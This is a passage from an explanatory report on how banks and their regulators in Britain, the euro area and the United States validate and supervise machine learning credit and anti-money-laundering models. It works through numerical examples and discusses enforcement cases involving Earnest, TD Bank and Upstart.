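For example, a bank's policy might give every machine learning model at least a medium rating for complexity, while its inventory lists some of them as low. Those models would then get a lighter check than the bank's own policy requires. The PRA did not say how many banks had mismatched rankings, or whether the cause was clerical error or an attempt to save validators work.

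It also warned that models that are minor individually can be important together. Suppose our bank uses the same boosted-tree method to build a model for each of five £20 million loan portfolios, but fully validates only models that cover more than £50 million. None of the five would get a full validation, yet if they all share the program that wrongly counts transfers between an applicant's own accounts as income, that error affects £100 million of loans.

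The PRA concluded that banks were not monitoring machine learning models often enough. Suppose our bank's model goes wrong on 1 January, so that 12 per cent of new borrowers will default instead of 8, and the bank loses £192 per loan. The validators look for missed payments in a loan's first three months as an early sign, so they can judge January's loans at the end of April. A monthly check would find the problem then, after 3,333 loans and £640,000 of losses. If the bank checks only at the end of March and September, the March check would be too early to find the problem, which could then last nine months and cost £1.44 million.

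However, frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each check has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, two checks a year give about an 8 per cent chance of at least one, and 12 checks give about 39 per cent. Each month's loans are also a smaller sample, so a real fault stands out less. If the bank runs the test more often, it therefore needs someone who understands this trade-off to set new limits.

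The PRA was most concerned about models that recalibrate themselves, which may be rare in lending. None of the 13 banks at the ECB's workshops let a model keep learning once it was in use. But a bank that retrains its model every month has a similar problem, because small changes can add up. Suppose the bank requires a new validation if an update changes more than 3 per cent of decisions, and each update changes 1 per cent. No update reaches the limit, yet after four months up to 4 per cent of decisions may differ from those of the version that the validators approved. The PRA recommends tracking such changes cumulatively, which in practice means comparing each update with the approved version instead of last month's.

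### Routine tests and false assumptions

Many standard tests assume that observations are independent and that the process behind them stays the same. The PRA warned that these assumptions do not often hold for machine learning and large datasets. It gave no example, but the validators' simplest test of a credit model shows how much it can matter when they fail.

In the earlier example, a model predicted 80 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, with a standard deviation of 8.6 if they default independently. If their defaults are correlated, the standard deviation becomes

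√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

where *n* is the number of borrowers, *p* is the probability of default and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 28.4. A result of 120 defaults, which had seemed almost impossible by chance, is then only 1.4 standard deviations above the prediction.

Adding borrowers from the same year barely helps, because they all share the same economy. The standard deviation of the default rate is 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 borrowers and still 2.7 with 10,000. The validator needs data from more years. The PRA's advice to use large and "heterogeneous" datasets makes sense for this reason, though the PRA gave it to reduce overfitting.

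The PRA also pointed out that developers often test models on clean data and then use them on messy data, which makes the test results too optimistic. It added that an ordinary split of a dataset into training and test samples can't show that the whole dataset differs from the bank's future customers. Our bank's records of past borrowers have this weakness because they leave out everyone it refused.

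### "Likely to mislead"

The PRA's bluntest warning was that using explainability tools on a machine learning model is likely to mislead people about the importance of features, and therefore about how the model behaves. The evidence was the Bank of England staff experiment on artificial data, not what happened in any bank.

One slide lists the ten features that each of four tools ranked highest for each of four models. The feature that mattered most came first in only five of the 16 lists. A feature whose true rank was 35th appeared in the top three in eight of the lists.

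Those eight lists all came from the random forest and the gradient-boosting model, and all four tools ranked this feature near the top for both. This suggests that the two models had learned to rely on the feature, perhaps because it was correlated with more important ones. If so, the tools described the models correctly, and the models differed from the formula that generated the data. Alternatively, the tools may share a flaw, since most of them score unrealistic combinations of features. We can't tell from the slide which explanation is right.

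The PRA's claim about how models behave therefore goes beyond what the experiment showed. A validator who understood SHAP well could reasonably dispute it with her supervisor. She would still have a weakness to report, because a model that relies on a stand-in for the real causes may fail if the correlation between the stand-in and those causes changes.

### What the British rules require

In SS1/23, the PRA calls for validation that provides "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge". It also expects a model to carry more risk if people struggle to explain it in non-technical terms or to anticipate its output from its inputs. By that standard, boosted trees are riskier than a scorecard even if they predict better.

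British rules also require each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for overall model risk management. That gives the manager a reason to ask whether the validators can do their job, though he may not be able to judge the answer. The board can delegate the work, but the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which explains the final rules, says directors should have a general understanding of model risk and be able to challenge their managers.

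Banks have to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and give the results to their boards. They don't routinely have to send the results to the PRA, but it can ask for them. Self-assessment is a poor way to detect a competence gap, because a team that has never heard of overfitted hyperparameters won't report that it fails to check for them. The PRA also planned to review a sample of banks itself in the first year.

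SS1/23 applies only to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA had proposed to cover every bank, but narrowed the scope while it worked out its rules for smaller ones. A small lender that uses the standard capital formulas could therefore use boosted trees to approve all its loans and remain outside SS1/23, although the PRA would still expect it to manage the risk.

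In April 2026 the PRA extended SS1/23 to the stress-testing models of banks already within its scope, according to Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article for the accountants Grant Thornton. Some of these models use machine learning to sort borrowers into groups. The PRA also clarified that it won't refuse a bank permission to use its own capital models merely because the bank does not yet comply with SS1/23. This gives new entrants time to hire and train validators, but removes a strong incentive to do so early.

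When the PRA consulted on the rules, it asked whether they were sufficient for machine learning. Of the 26 respondents, 11 addressed the question, and they broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient. That is plausible, since validators have to check design, results and monitoring whatever the method. But some also said machine learning brought extra difficulties, and one suggested that practical examples of explainability would help. At the roundtables in October 2025, the PRA was still asking firms what further guidance they needed.

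Respondents also said that they could not always reproduce a vendor's documentation in full, and the PRA accepted that vendors have no duty to disclose their secrets. It asks banks to obtain enough detail to validate their own use of the model. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the bank to judge how much detail is enough. A validator who knows little about boosted trees may accept documentation that a specialist would find inadequate.

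### The euro area: strict rules for capital models

European supervisors have addressed machine learning mainly in models that calculate capital, as the EBA did in its 2021 paper. In July 2025 the ECB published a revised guide to internal models (ECB, 2025), which clarified how banks may use machine learning in them. Management Solutions' *Guide to internal models* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes the revision as the ECB's first comprehensive set of expectations on machine learning, with a focus on explainability, justified complexity and strong governance. The ECB updated the guide again in June 2026 and kept those expectations, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

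ADVISORI's *ECB Guide to Internal Models*, a blog post by another consultancy, interprets the ECB's guide as requiring validators and auditors to check machine learning models particularly strictly. The guide also covers how validators should document their decisions. None of this makes them more competent, but a detailed record of why a validator accepted a model is harder to fake than a chart. If the validator writes that the boosted trees passed because their AUC was 0.014 higher than the scorecard's, a supervisor can ask how many combinations of settings the developers tried.

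The expectation that banks justify complexity may be more useful to validators than any rule about explanations. At a bank like Nykredit, where boosted trees improved AUC by 0.003 on later borrowers, the developers would struggle to justify them, so a validator who is unsure about the trees could reject them on grounds that her managers understand. At a bank where the improvement was 0.035, she would still need the skills to judge whether it was real and worth the extra risk.

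However, the guide covers only the models that banks use to calculate capital, as CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) points out. It does not cover a separate model that decides who gets a loan. The banks at the ECB's workshops were using AI to score credit applications. De Palma and colleagues at UniCredit said that validators concentrate on capital models because regulation requires it. The euro area may therefore apply its most detailed rules to models in which banks use relatively little machine learning.

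The European Union's AI Act will fill part of that gap. It classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes obligations including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. CRA, a consultancy, wrote in July 2026 that these would apply from 2 December 2027 under a provisional agreement that still needed formal adoption. American banks with European customers will also have to comply.

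### The American guidance of April 2026

The US agencies took a lighter approach when they replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, SR 26-2, keeps the idea of effective challenge and the three parts of validation. But the agencies say that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe way.

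The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks normally fall outside it, unless they use many complex models or do business that a community bank usually wouldn't. Smaller banks also often have the fewest specialists and depend most on vendors.

Banks can also do less for models they consider immaterial, and may only need to identify them, monitor their performance and watch for changes that would make them material. The agencies measure materiality by how much depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. They treat complexity as a separate part of the risk, so boosted trees still count as riskier than a scorecard used for the same loans.

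American and British supervisors seem to disagree about how far validators can rely on explainability tools. The US agencies accept that a validator may find "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models more practical than assessing the model's theory. Six months earlier, the PRA had told banks that the most common explainability tools were likely to mislead them. A bank that operates in both countries could use a SHAP chart as evidence of conceptual soundness in the US and have the PRA question the same chart.

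The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the American agencies also want critical analysis of the evidence, and their phrase covers more than SHAP. It would include the 17 charts of an additive model, which are exact. Comparing boosted trees with a logistic regression is also a good test. Still, a validator who doesn't understand the theory behind a model is unlikely to understand its SHAP values much better. The guidance may make it easier for her to complete the report without the knowledge needed to judge the model.

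The countries also define models differently. The American definition covers only quantitative estimates, and CRA thinks it may exclude k-means clustering, a machine learning method that groups similar customers. The PRA deliberately included methods with qualitative outputs, such as systems that recommend products, and gave anti-money-laundering systems as an example of complex tools that may need similar controls. Canada's guideline is broader still and, according to CRA, covers almost any algorithm that turns data into an output. A bank could therefore need to validate a customer-grouping tool in Britain and Canada but not in the United States.

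### Sensible proportion or weaker pressure?

Supporters of the new guidance argue that the old approach used scarce expertise in the wrong places. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that SR 11-7 was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models. Our bank would face that second risk if it rejected a sound fraud model because its validators couldn't assess it. It would continue to miss fraud that the model would have caught.

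CRA found mixed reactions among model risk professionals, but many welcomed the chance to concentrate on the models that matter most. This could narrow a capacity gap quickly, because a bank no longer has to fear that an examiner will object if it skips the annual review of a minor scorecard. CRA sells advice on model risk programmes, so it has an interest in banks redesigning them.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially about AI agents. The guidance still covers boosted trees, since the agencies say their principles apply to machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic. Its effect on validators' skills is more indirect. A head of validation could once justify hiring a machine learning specialist by telling the board that examiners would otherwise criticise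 the bank. Now she has to persuade the board that the specialist is worth the salary before anything has gone wrong.

Other changes to American supervision make this argument stronger. The Federal Reserve now makes formal demands for corrective action only when a problem poses a material financial risk, according to a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025). For lesser problems, examiners can make observations that banks are free to ignore. An examiner might find that nobody on a bank's validation team can explain how the developers chose their hyperparameters. If the model has made money for two years, she may struggle to show a material financial risk, even though the bank does not know how the model would perform in a recession.

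Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

Both readings can be right about different banks. A large bank with a hundred validators and a few important machine learning models will probably use the freedom to move validators to those models, and it still faces supervisory action if its lending becomes unsafe. A bank with $20 billion in assets, two validators and a vendor's credit model had little capacity to begin with, and now has less outside pressure to build any. It is too early for surveys to show either effect. The best sign would be how banks use the time they save. If the number of validators who can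 test machine learning models doesn't rise, the guidance has mainly saved banks money.

At the same time, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of AI. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. In the meantime, the OCC has asked for comments on proposed guidance about third parties, according to OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026). The guidance could eventually affect how much vendors have to tell banks.

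### Instructions for examiners

In November the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners to assess AI. Its 16 components include testing, monitoring, documentation and independent challenge. A recent executive order uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems more capable than people. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, because the April guidance already covers other models.

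It tells examiners to classify AI by what would happen if it failed, how much freedom it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible but incomplete, because a model's risk also depends on the chance that nobody finds a fault. Faults can be harder to find in an advanced system, so two systems with the same powers may still need very different reviewers.

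*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It adds that the rules for validating ordinary models may be useful for AI, but that a bank can adapt how often it validates a system and how independent the reviewers are. Examiners will need to judge whether each adaptation is reasonable. For example, a bank might let developers test an AI agent every week for a good reason, such as the agent changing too often for a separate team to test it, or only because nobody else at the bank knows how.

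The OCC used AI to help write the framework and reports that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it puts the OCC in the same position as a bank whose validators draft their reports with an AI assistant, because the quality of the check depends on the reviewer.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published a similar aid in September 2026. It contains questions, lists of documents and risk levels that examiners may use.

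Such material helps an examiner new to the subject ask good questions, but she also has to recognise a bad answer. Suppose she asks how the developers chose a boosted-tree model's settings, and they reply that they tried 200 combinations and kept the one that did best on the test sample. She may note that the process was thorough. A specialist would realise that the developers no longer have an untouched test sample, so the bank doesn't know how accurate its model is.

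Since April, examiners have had fewer federal instructions for ordinary machine learning models. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* lists the withdrawn documents, which include SR 11-7, the model risk booklet of the OCC's handbook and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The 1997 guidance was probably of little use for boosted trees. The replacement guidance is 12 pages long and describes validation in general terms, so examiners now have to rely more on what they already know.

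### Can supervisors judge the models?

Some supervisors can clearly judge these models. The Bank of England staff who tested the explainability tools found weaknesses that most banks' validation reports would not mention. The EBA's 2021 paper discussed hyperparameters and the sensitivity of retrained models in detail. These supervisors would give a bank's model a serious review.

It is much less clear how many such specialists the PRA has, or how often they look at a bank's model. The PRA's two firmest findings were that inventories didn't match policies and that policies set no numerical limits. An examiner could discover both by reading documents, without understanding machine learning. The findings that took technical skill came from artificial data. The roundtables therefore show that the PRA has specialists, but not that they have tested many banks' models.

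Even good supervisors can get technical points wrong. Apart from the claim about model behaviour, the PRA wrote in its slides that falling performance "is a consequence of poor model development testing". Poor testing is sometimes the cause, but developers can't test for concept drift that begins after the model goes live. A bank that took the statement literally might blame its developers for such drift, or assume that a well-tested model needs little monitoring.

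In the United States, staff numbers are a more immediate concern. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the three federal banking agencies have been reducing their staff. They are also asking banks more about AI, and by June 2026 examiners had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain risks from AI. Examiners probably have less time to check each answer as a result, though these reports give no figures for machine learning specialists.

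Supervisors with fewer examiners can rely on the banks' own auditors. The Federal Reserve has told its examiners to do this in certain cases when confirming that a bank has fixed a problem, and it encourages them to use the work of other agencies. Auditors know the bank well and are there all year, so they may notice that a fix has failed long before the next examination.

But the April guidance says that auditors should generally not repeat the validators' work. CRA expects them to retest models less and focus on whether the bank's system of controls is sound. If the auditor relies on the validator's tests and the examiner relies on the auditor, only the validator has tested the model.

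Suppose each of the three has a one-in-two chance of finding a particular fault by testing the model. If all three test it independently, the fault has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. If only the validator tests it, and the others check that her report is complete, that chance rises to one in two. In practice, many reviewers trained on scorecards and would overlook the same things, so three tests would be less effective than this calculation suggests, but still better than one.

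According to Xiao, regulators and risk professionals also worry that if supervisors depend on auditors, business units may put more pressure on the auditors to report that all is well. An examiner can leave after angering a head of lending, but an auditor has to keep working in the same building. The auditor is especially vulnerable if she lacks the technical knowledge to defend her criticism.

Supervisors can compare banks, which no validator can do. Suppose a supervisor asked ten banks to score the same 10,000 anonymised loan applications. If nine of them estimated a default risk of between 14 and 17 per cent for a group of self-employed applicants and the tenth estimated 8 per cent, the supervisor would know which bank to question without examining how any of the models work. A small team of specialists could run this exercise for a whole country. The comparison would be rough, because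 banks collect different information and lend to different people. It would also miss any faults the banks share, and banks that buy their models from the same vendor may well share some.

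## Has weak validation of these models done harm?

The best-known public cases do not show a bank losing money or breaking the law because its validators misunderstood a machine learning model. Some show serious harm from systems that nobody had tested properly, but those systems used simple rules or scorecards, and in the largest case staff already knew about the faults. The lack of machine learning cases is reassuring only to the extent that outsiders would have been able to see the harm.

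### What validators found at one bank

*Analyzing Credit Risk Model Problems through NLP-Based Clustering and Machine Learning* (Lis, Kubkowski and colleagues, 2023) studies 657 findings that validators at a large international banking group recorded between January 2019 and December 2022. Each record included a description of the problem, the person responsible for fixing it and a deadline. The validators also assigned each finding to one of nine areas.

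| Area | What it covers | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input | Quality and suitability of the data | 181 | 28% |
| Model design | Statistical method and assumptions | 139 | 21% |
| Model output | Accuracy of the predictions | 103 | 16% |
| Margin of conservatism | Extra caution added for uncertainty | 69 | 11% |
| Documentation | Description of the model, code and data | 52 | 8% |
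| Model environment | Fit between the model and the loans it covers | 45 | 7% |
| Implementation | Correct set-up in the bank's systems | 29 | 4% |
| Impact assessment | Effect on the bank's finances | 21 | 3% |
| Model use | Suitability for each purpose | 18 | 3% |

Data problems were the most common finding, but data may not have been the models' weakest point. The bank's validators check every area of a new model, while their compulsory annual reviews focus mainly on input, environment and output. Because they check the data every year and the design mostly once, they would record more data faults even if design faults were equally common.

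The areas also overlap. The researchers trained boosted trees to assign findings to areas from their text. The trees classified all 394 training findings correctly, but only 80 per cent of the 131 test findings, including four of the nine about documentation. Some of the test errors come from overfitting, but the researchers also point out that a design fault and a poor description of it can be hard to tell apart.

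Validators rated the severity of each finding, but the paper doesn't report how many were serious. A missing paragraph in a manual and an error that understates every customer's risk each count as one finding. All the models were used to calculate capital, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as machine learning.

The study shows that this bank's validators found plenty of faults, about 164 a year, but it can't show how many they missed. A bank could estimate that by having two teams review the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults:

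total faults ≈ 20 × 15/10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 faults, so they probably missed about five. But this assumes that the teams don't share blind spots. If both trained on scorecards, and the model has another 15 faults that only a machine learning specialist would recognise, the estimated total is still 30 but the true total is 45, so the teams have missed 20.

### Harm without machine learning

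The Apple Card case, which critics of credit algorithms often cite, isn't evidence about whether weak validation has done harm. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Cickovic and Serafino still used the case in 2026 to show why opaque models matter, without mentioning that result. The New York report doesn't establish that the model used machine learning or discuss who validated it.

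Earnest, a student lender that is not a bank, agreed in 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. The state attorney general's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), refers to "AI models". The settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, uses that term for any algorithmic tool that makes automated lending decisions. It describes the disputed model as a "scorecard model", with variables and weights that people had chosen. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised. Earnest denies the allegations.

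The attorney general also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Testing would have required no knowledge of machine learning, only a comparison of approvals for different groups with and without the college variable. The settlement doesn't mention any validators.

More skilled validators might have helped with a later model, which Earnest allegedly designed to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. If such a model matched the old decisions 95 per cent of the time, its developers could report 95 per cent accuracy without anyone checking whether it predicted repayment. A good validator would ask what outcome the model was predicting.

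Another allegation is more relevant to explainability. Earnest used a program to generate its reasons for refusing applicants. When the program failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work one out "without insight" into the model's decision. The settlement now requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models and gives accurate reasons. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its lending models and adopt a model risk policy, as larger banks already do.

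TD Bank's case was far bigger. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) fined the bank $1.3 billion for failures in its money-laundering controls. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that the Justice Department's criminal penalty and forfeiture added almost $1.9 billion.

The failures FinCEN describes involved rules and thresholds. In 2008 TD adopted some of its vendor's standard rules without considering whether they suited its products. The system could not monitor 98 per cent of domestic ACH payments, the ordinary electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. Later internal reports wrongly stated that it covered ACH payments, because nobody had tested which transactions it monitored. When the bank's auditors examined its money-laundering risk assessment, they checked whether controls existed but not whether staff used them properly.

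One fault that was especially easy to find was that TD monitored payments through Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, with rules it had written for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. But Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could set off the alert only by using up the whole 30-day limit within those five days.

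A validator could have found this gap by comparing two numbers, but the bank might still not have fixed it. Employees proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments in 2012, and a senior manager rejected the idea. The bank's heads of anti-money-laundering work listed keeping the programme within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. From August 2023 managers compared the old system with its replacement. One presentation showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month, an increase of 123 per cent, which implies that the old one covered about $179 billion. Executives did nothing to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gap.

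FinCEN linked money that passed through TD to numerous prosecutions, and concluded that an adequate programme could probably have prevented or limited some of the crimes, or at least led to earlier reports. TD admitted only the facts set out in its plea agreements with the Justice Department. A specialist in boosted trees would have made little difference, because by FinCEN's account the bank needed more money and staff, and managers willing to act on bad news.

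### A model that changed during its review

Upstart's lending model does use machine learning. Upstart is a lending platform, not a bank, and depends on money from other lenders and investors. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups that independent reviewers would test the model for discrimination. The law firm Relman Colfax led the work with two other firms, and their final report is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). The reviewers had a narrower job than a bank's validators, but they had the independence and much of the expertise that effective challenge requires.

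The reviewers found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race or sex. The report acknowledges that their test could not show whether variables acted as proxies in combination, as part-time work and a gap in earnings might for sex. The reviewers also found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. That alone doesn't prove a violation of the law, but it led them to look for another model that would perform nearly as well with a smaller disparity.

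They found one that would probably have worked, but Upstart updated its model before they had finished the analysis, so they recommended that Upstart apply their methods to future versions. Safeguards for confidential data had made the testing much slower than an internal review would have been. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had a similar difficulty. It had protected Upstart from fair-lending charges over its lending algorithm, but Upstart asked to end that protection so it could change its models.

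Upstart adopted nearly all of the reviewers' recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. The reviewers estimated a plausible range for the current model's performance and would accept an alternative whose measured performance fell within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly.

Suppose the current model's AUC is 0.780 with a standard error of 0.005, so its 95 per cent range runs from about 0.770 to 0.790. An alternative with an AUC of 0.774 is inside that range, and the reviewers' method would accept it. But both models are tested on the same borrowers, so luck affects them in much the same way. If their errors have a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference is

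√(2 × 0.005² × (1 − 0.98)) = 0.001

The difference of 0.006 is then six standard errors, far too large to be chance. Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate than another. But the reviewers' main point was that a real difference can be too small to matter in practice. Relman Colfax warns that if lenders reject every alternative that measures slightly worse, they will rarely adopt a less discriminatory one. This is a fair objection, but a range like the one in the example is an awkward way to decide which differences matter, because its width depends on the number of borrowers in the test. With a quarter as many borrowers, the range would be twice as wide and would admit much worse models.

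More skill would not have resolved the disagreement, because it was partly about what a court would require. The reviewers also had no power to make Upstart accept their standard. Some Black applicants may have missed out on loans as a result, but the report doesn't estimate how many. The reviewers hadn't checked whether the alternative would predict less accurately for some groups.

### Why the public record is thin

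Upstart was unusual in letting outsiders test its model and publish their conclusions. Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would have refused, and reports that few public documents, if any, apply the usual fair-lending tests to real credit models.

Bank supervisors see much more, but their findings about individual banks are normally confidential, and the banks usually can't disclose them. If examiners discover that validators approved a faulty model and the bank then replaces it, the public is unlikely to hear about it. Supervisors publish general observations, but they don't name banks or connect a weakness to a particular loss. Penalty documents contain more detail, but authorities mostly issue them when they think a bank has broken the law. These documents also concentrate on the breach, so they may not record whether anyone understood the model.

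Losses are hard to interpret even when they are public. Suppose our bank expects 800 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and gets 1,200. Shareholders will see the loss, but they can't tell whether the model was wrong or unemployment rose. The bank can score the same borrowers with its old scorecard. If the scorecard predicts 1,150 defaults, the new model probably missed something. If it also predicts 800, the economy is a more likely cause, though both models could share a fault.

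Blaming the validators takes further evidence. The fault must have existed when they approved the model, and it must have been detectable with a reasonable test. Someone then has to find out why they didn't run that test, since they may not have known about it or may not have had time because other models were waiting for review.

Many machine learning credit models have also never been used in a severe downturn. The pandemic was a severe shock, but government support and payment holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting. If a severe downturn begins in one year out of 15 on average, and each year's risk is independent, the chance that none began during a model's seven years of use is (14/15)⁷, or about 62 per cent. A good record over those years is therefore weak evidence that the model would work in a severe downturn.

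### How reassuring is the lack of cases?

An optimist could argue that the skills gap matters little. Banks can test a model's predictions and limit its use without understanding every decision tree in it. Lis and colleagues' study shows that ordinary validation can find many faults. If machine learning models were regularly causing large losses that better validators would have prevented, at least one clear case should be public by now.

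A pessimist would reply that the harm is either hidden or still to come. How far the lack of cases should change anyone's mind depends on how visible the harm would be. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the gap is serious or minor, and that a minor gap would leave no clear public case 98 per cent of the time. If a serious gap would also have stayed hidden so far with a probability of 80 per cent, then

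P(serious | no public case) = 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45 per cent

The lack of known cases of harm has hardly changed the estimated probability of a serious gap in validation. But if such a gap had only a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden, the estimate would fall to about 17 per cent.

For card fraud models, the stronger argument is that weak validation has done little harm. Criminals test these models every day and most victims complain, so a widespread failure would be hard to miss. The banks at the ECB's workshops also reported lower losses.

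The lack of cases is less reassuring for lending. A model that works in good years may fail in a recession, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the model treats people like her unfairly, because she sees only her own refusal. The lack of cases is least reassuring for money-laundering detection, because the bank rarely learns what its system missed.

The known cases also took a long time to become public. Earnest stopped using the college variable in 2017 and settled in 2025. TD's staff knew in 2012 that the bank wasn't monitoring domestic ACH payments, and FinCEN published its order 12 years later. Those faults were in a scorecard and a set of rules, which are easier to check than boosted trees. If faults in machine learning models take as long to become public, many of those that validators missed in the late 2010s would only be emerging now.
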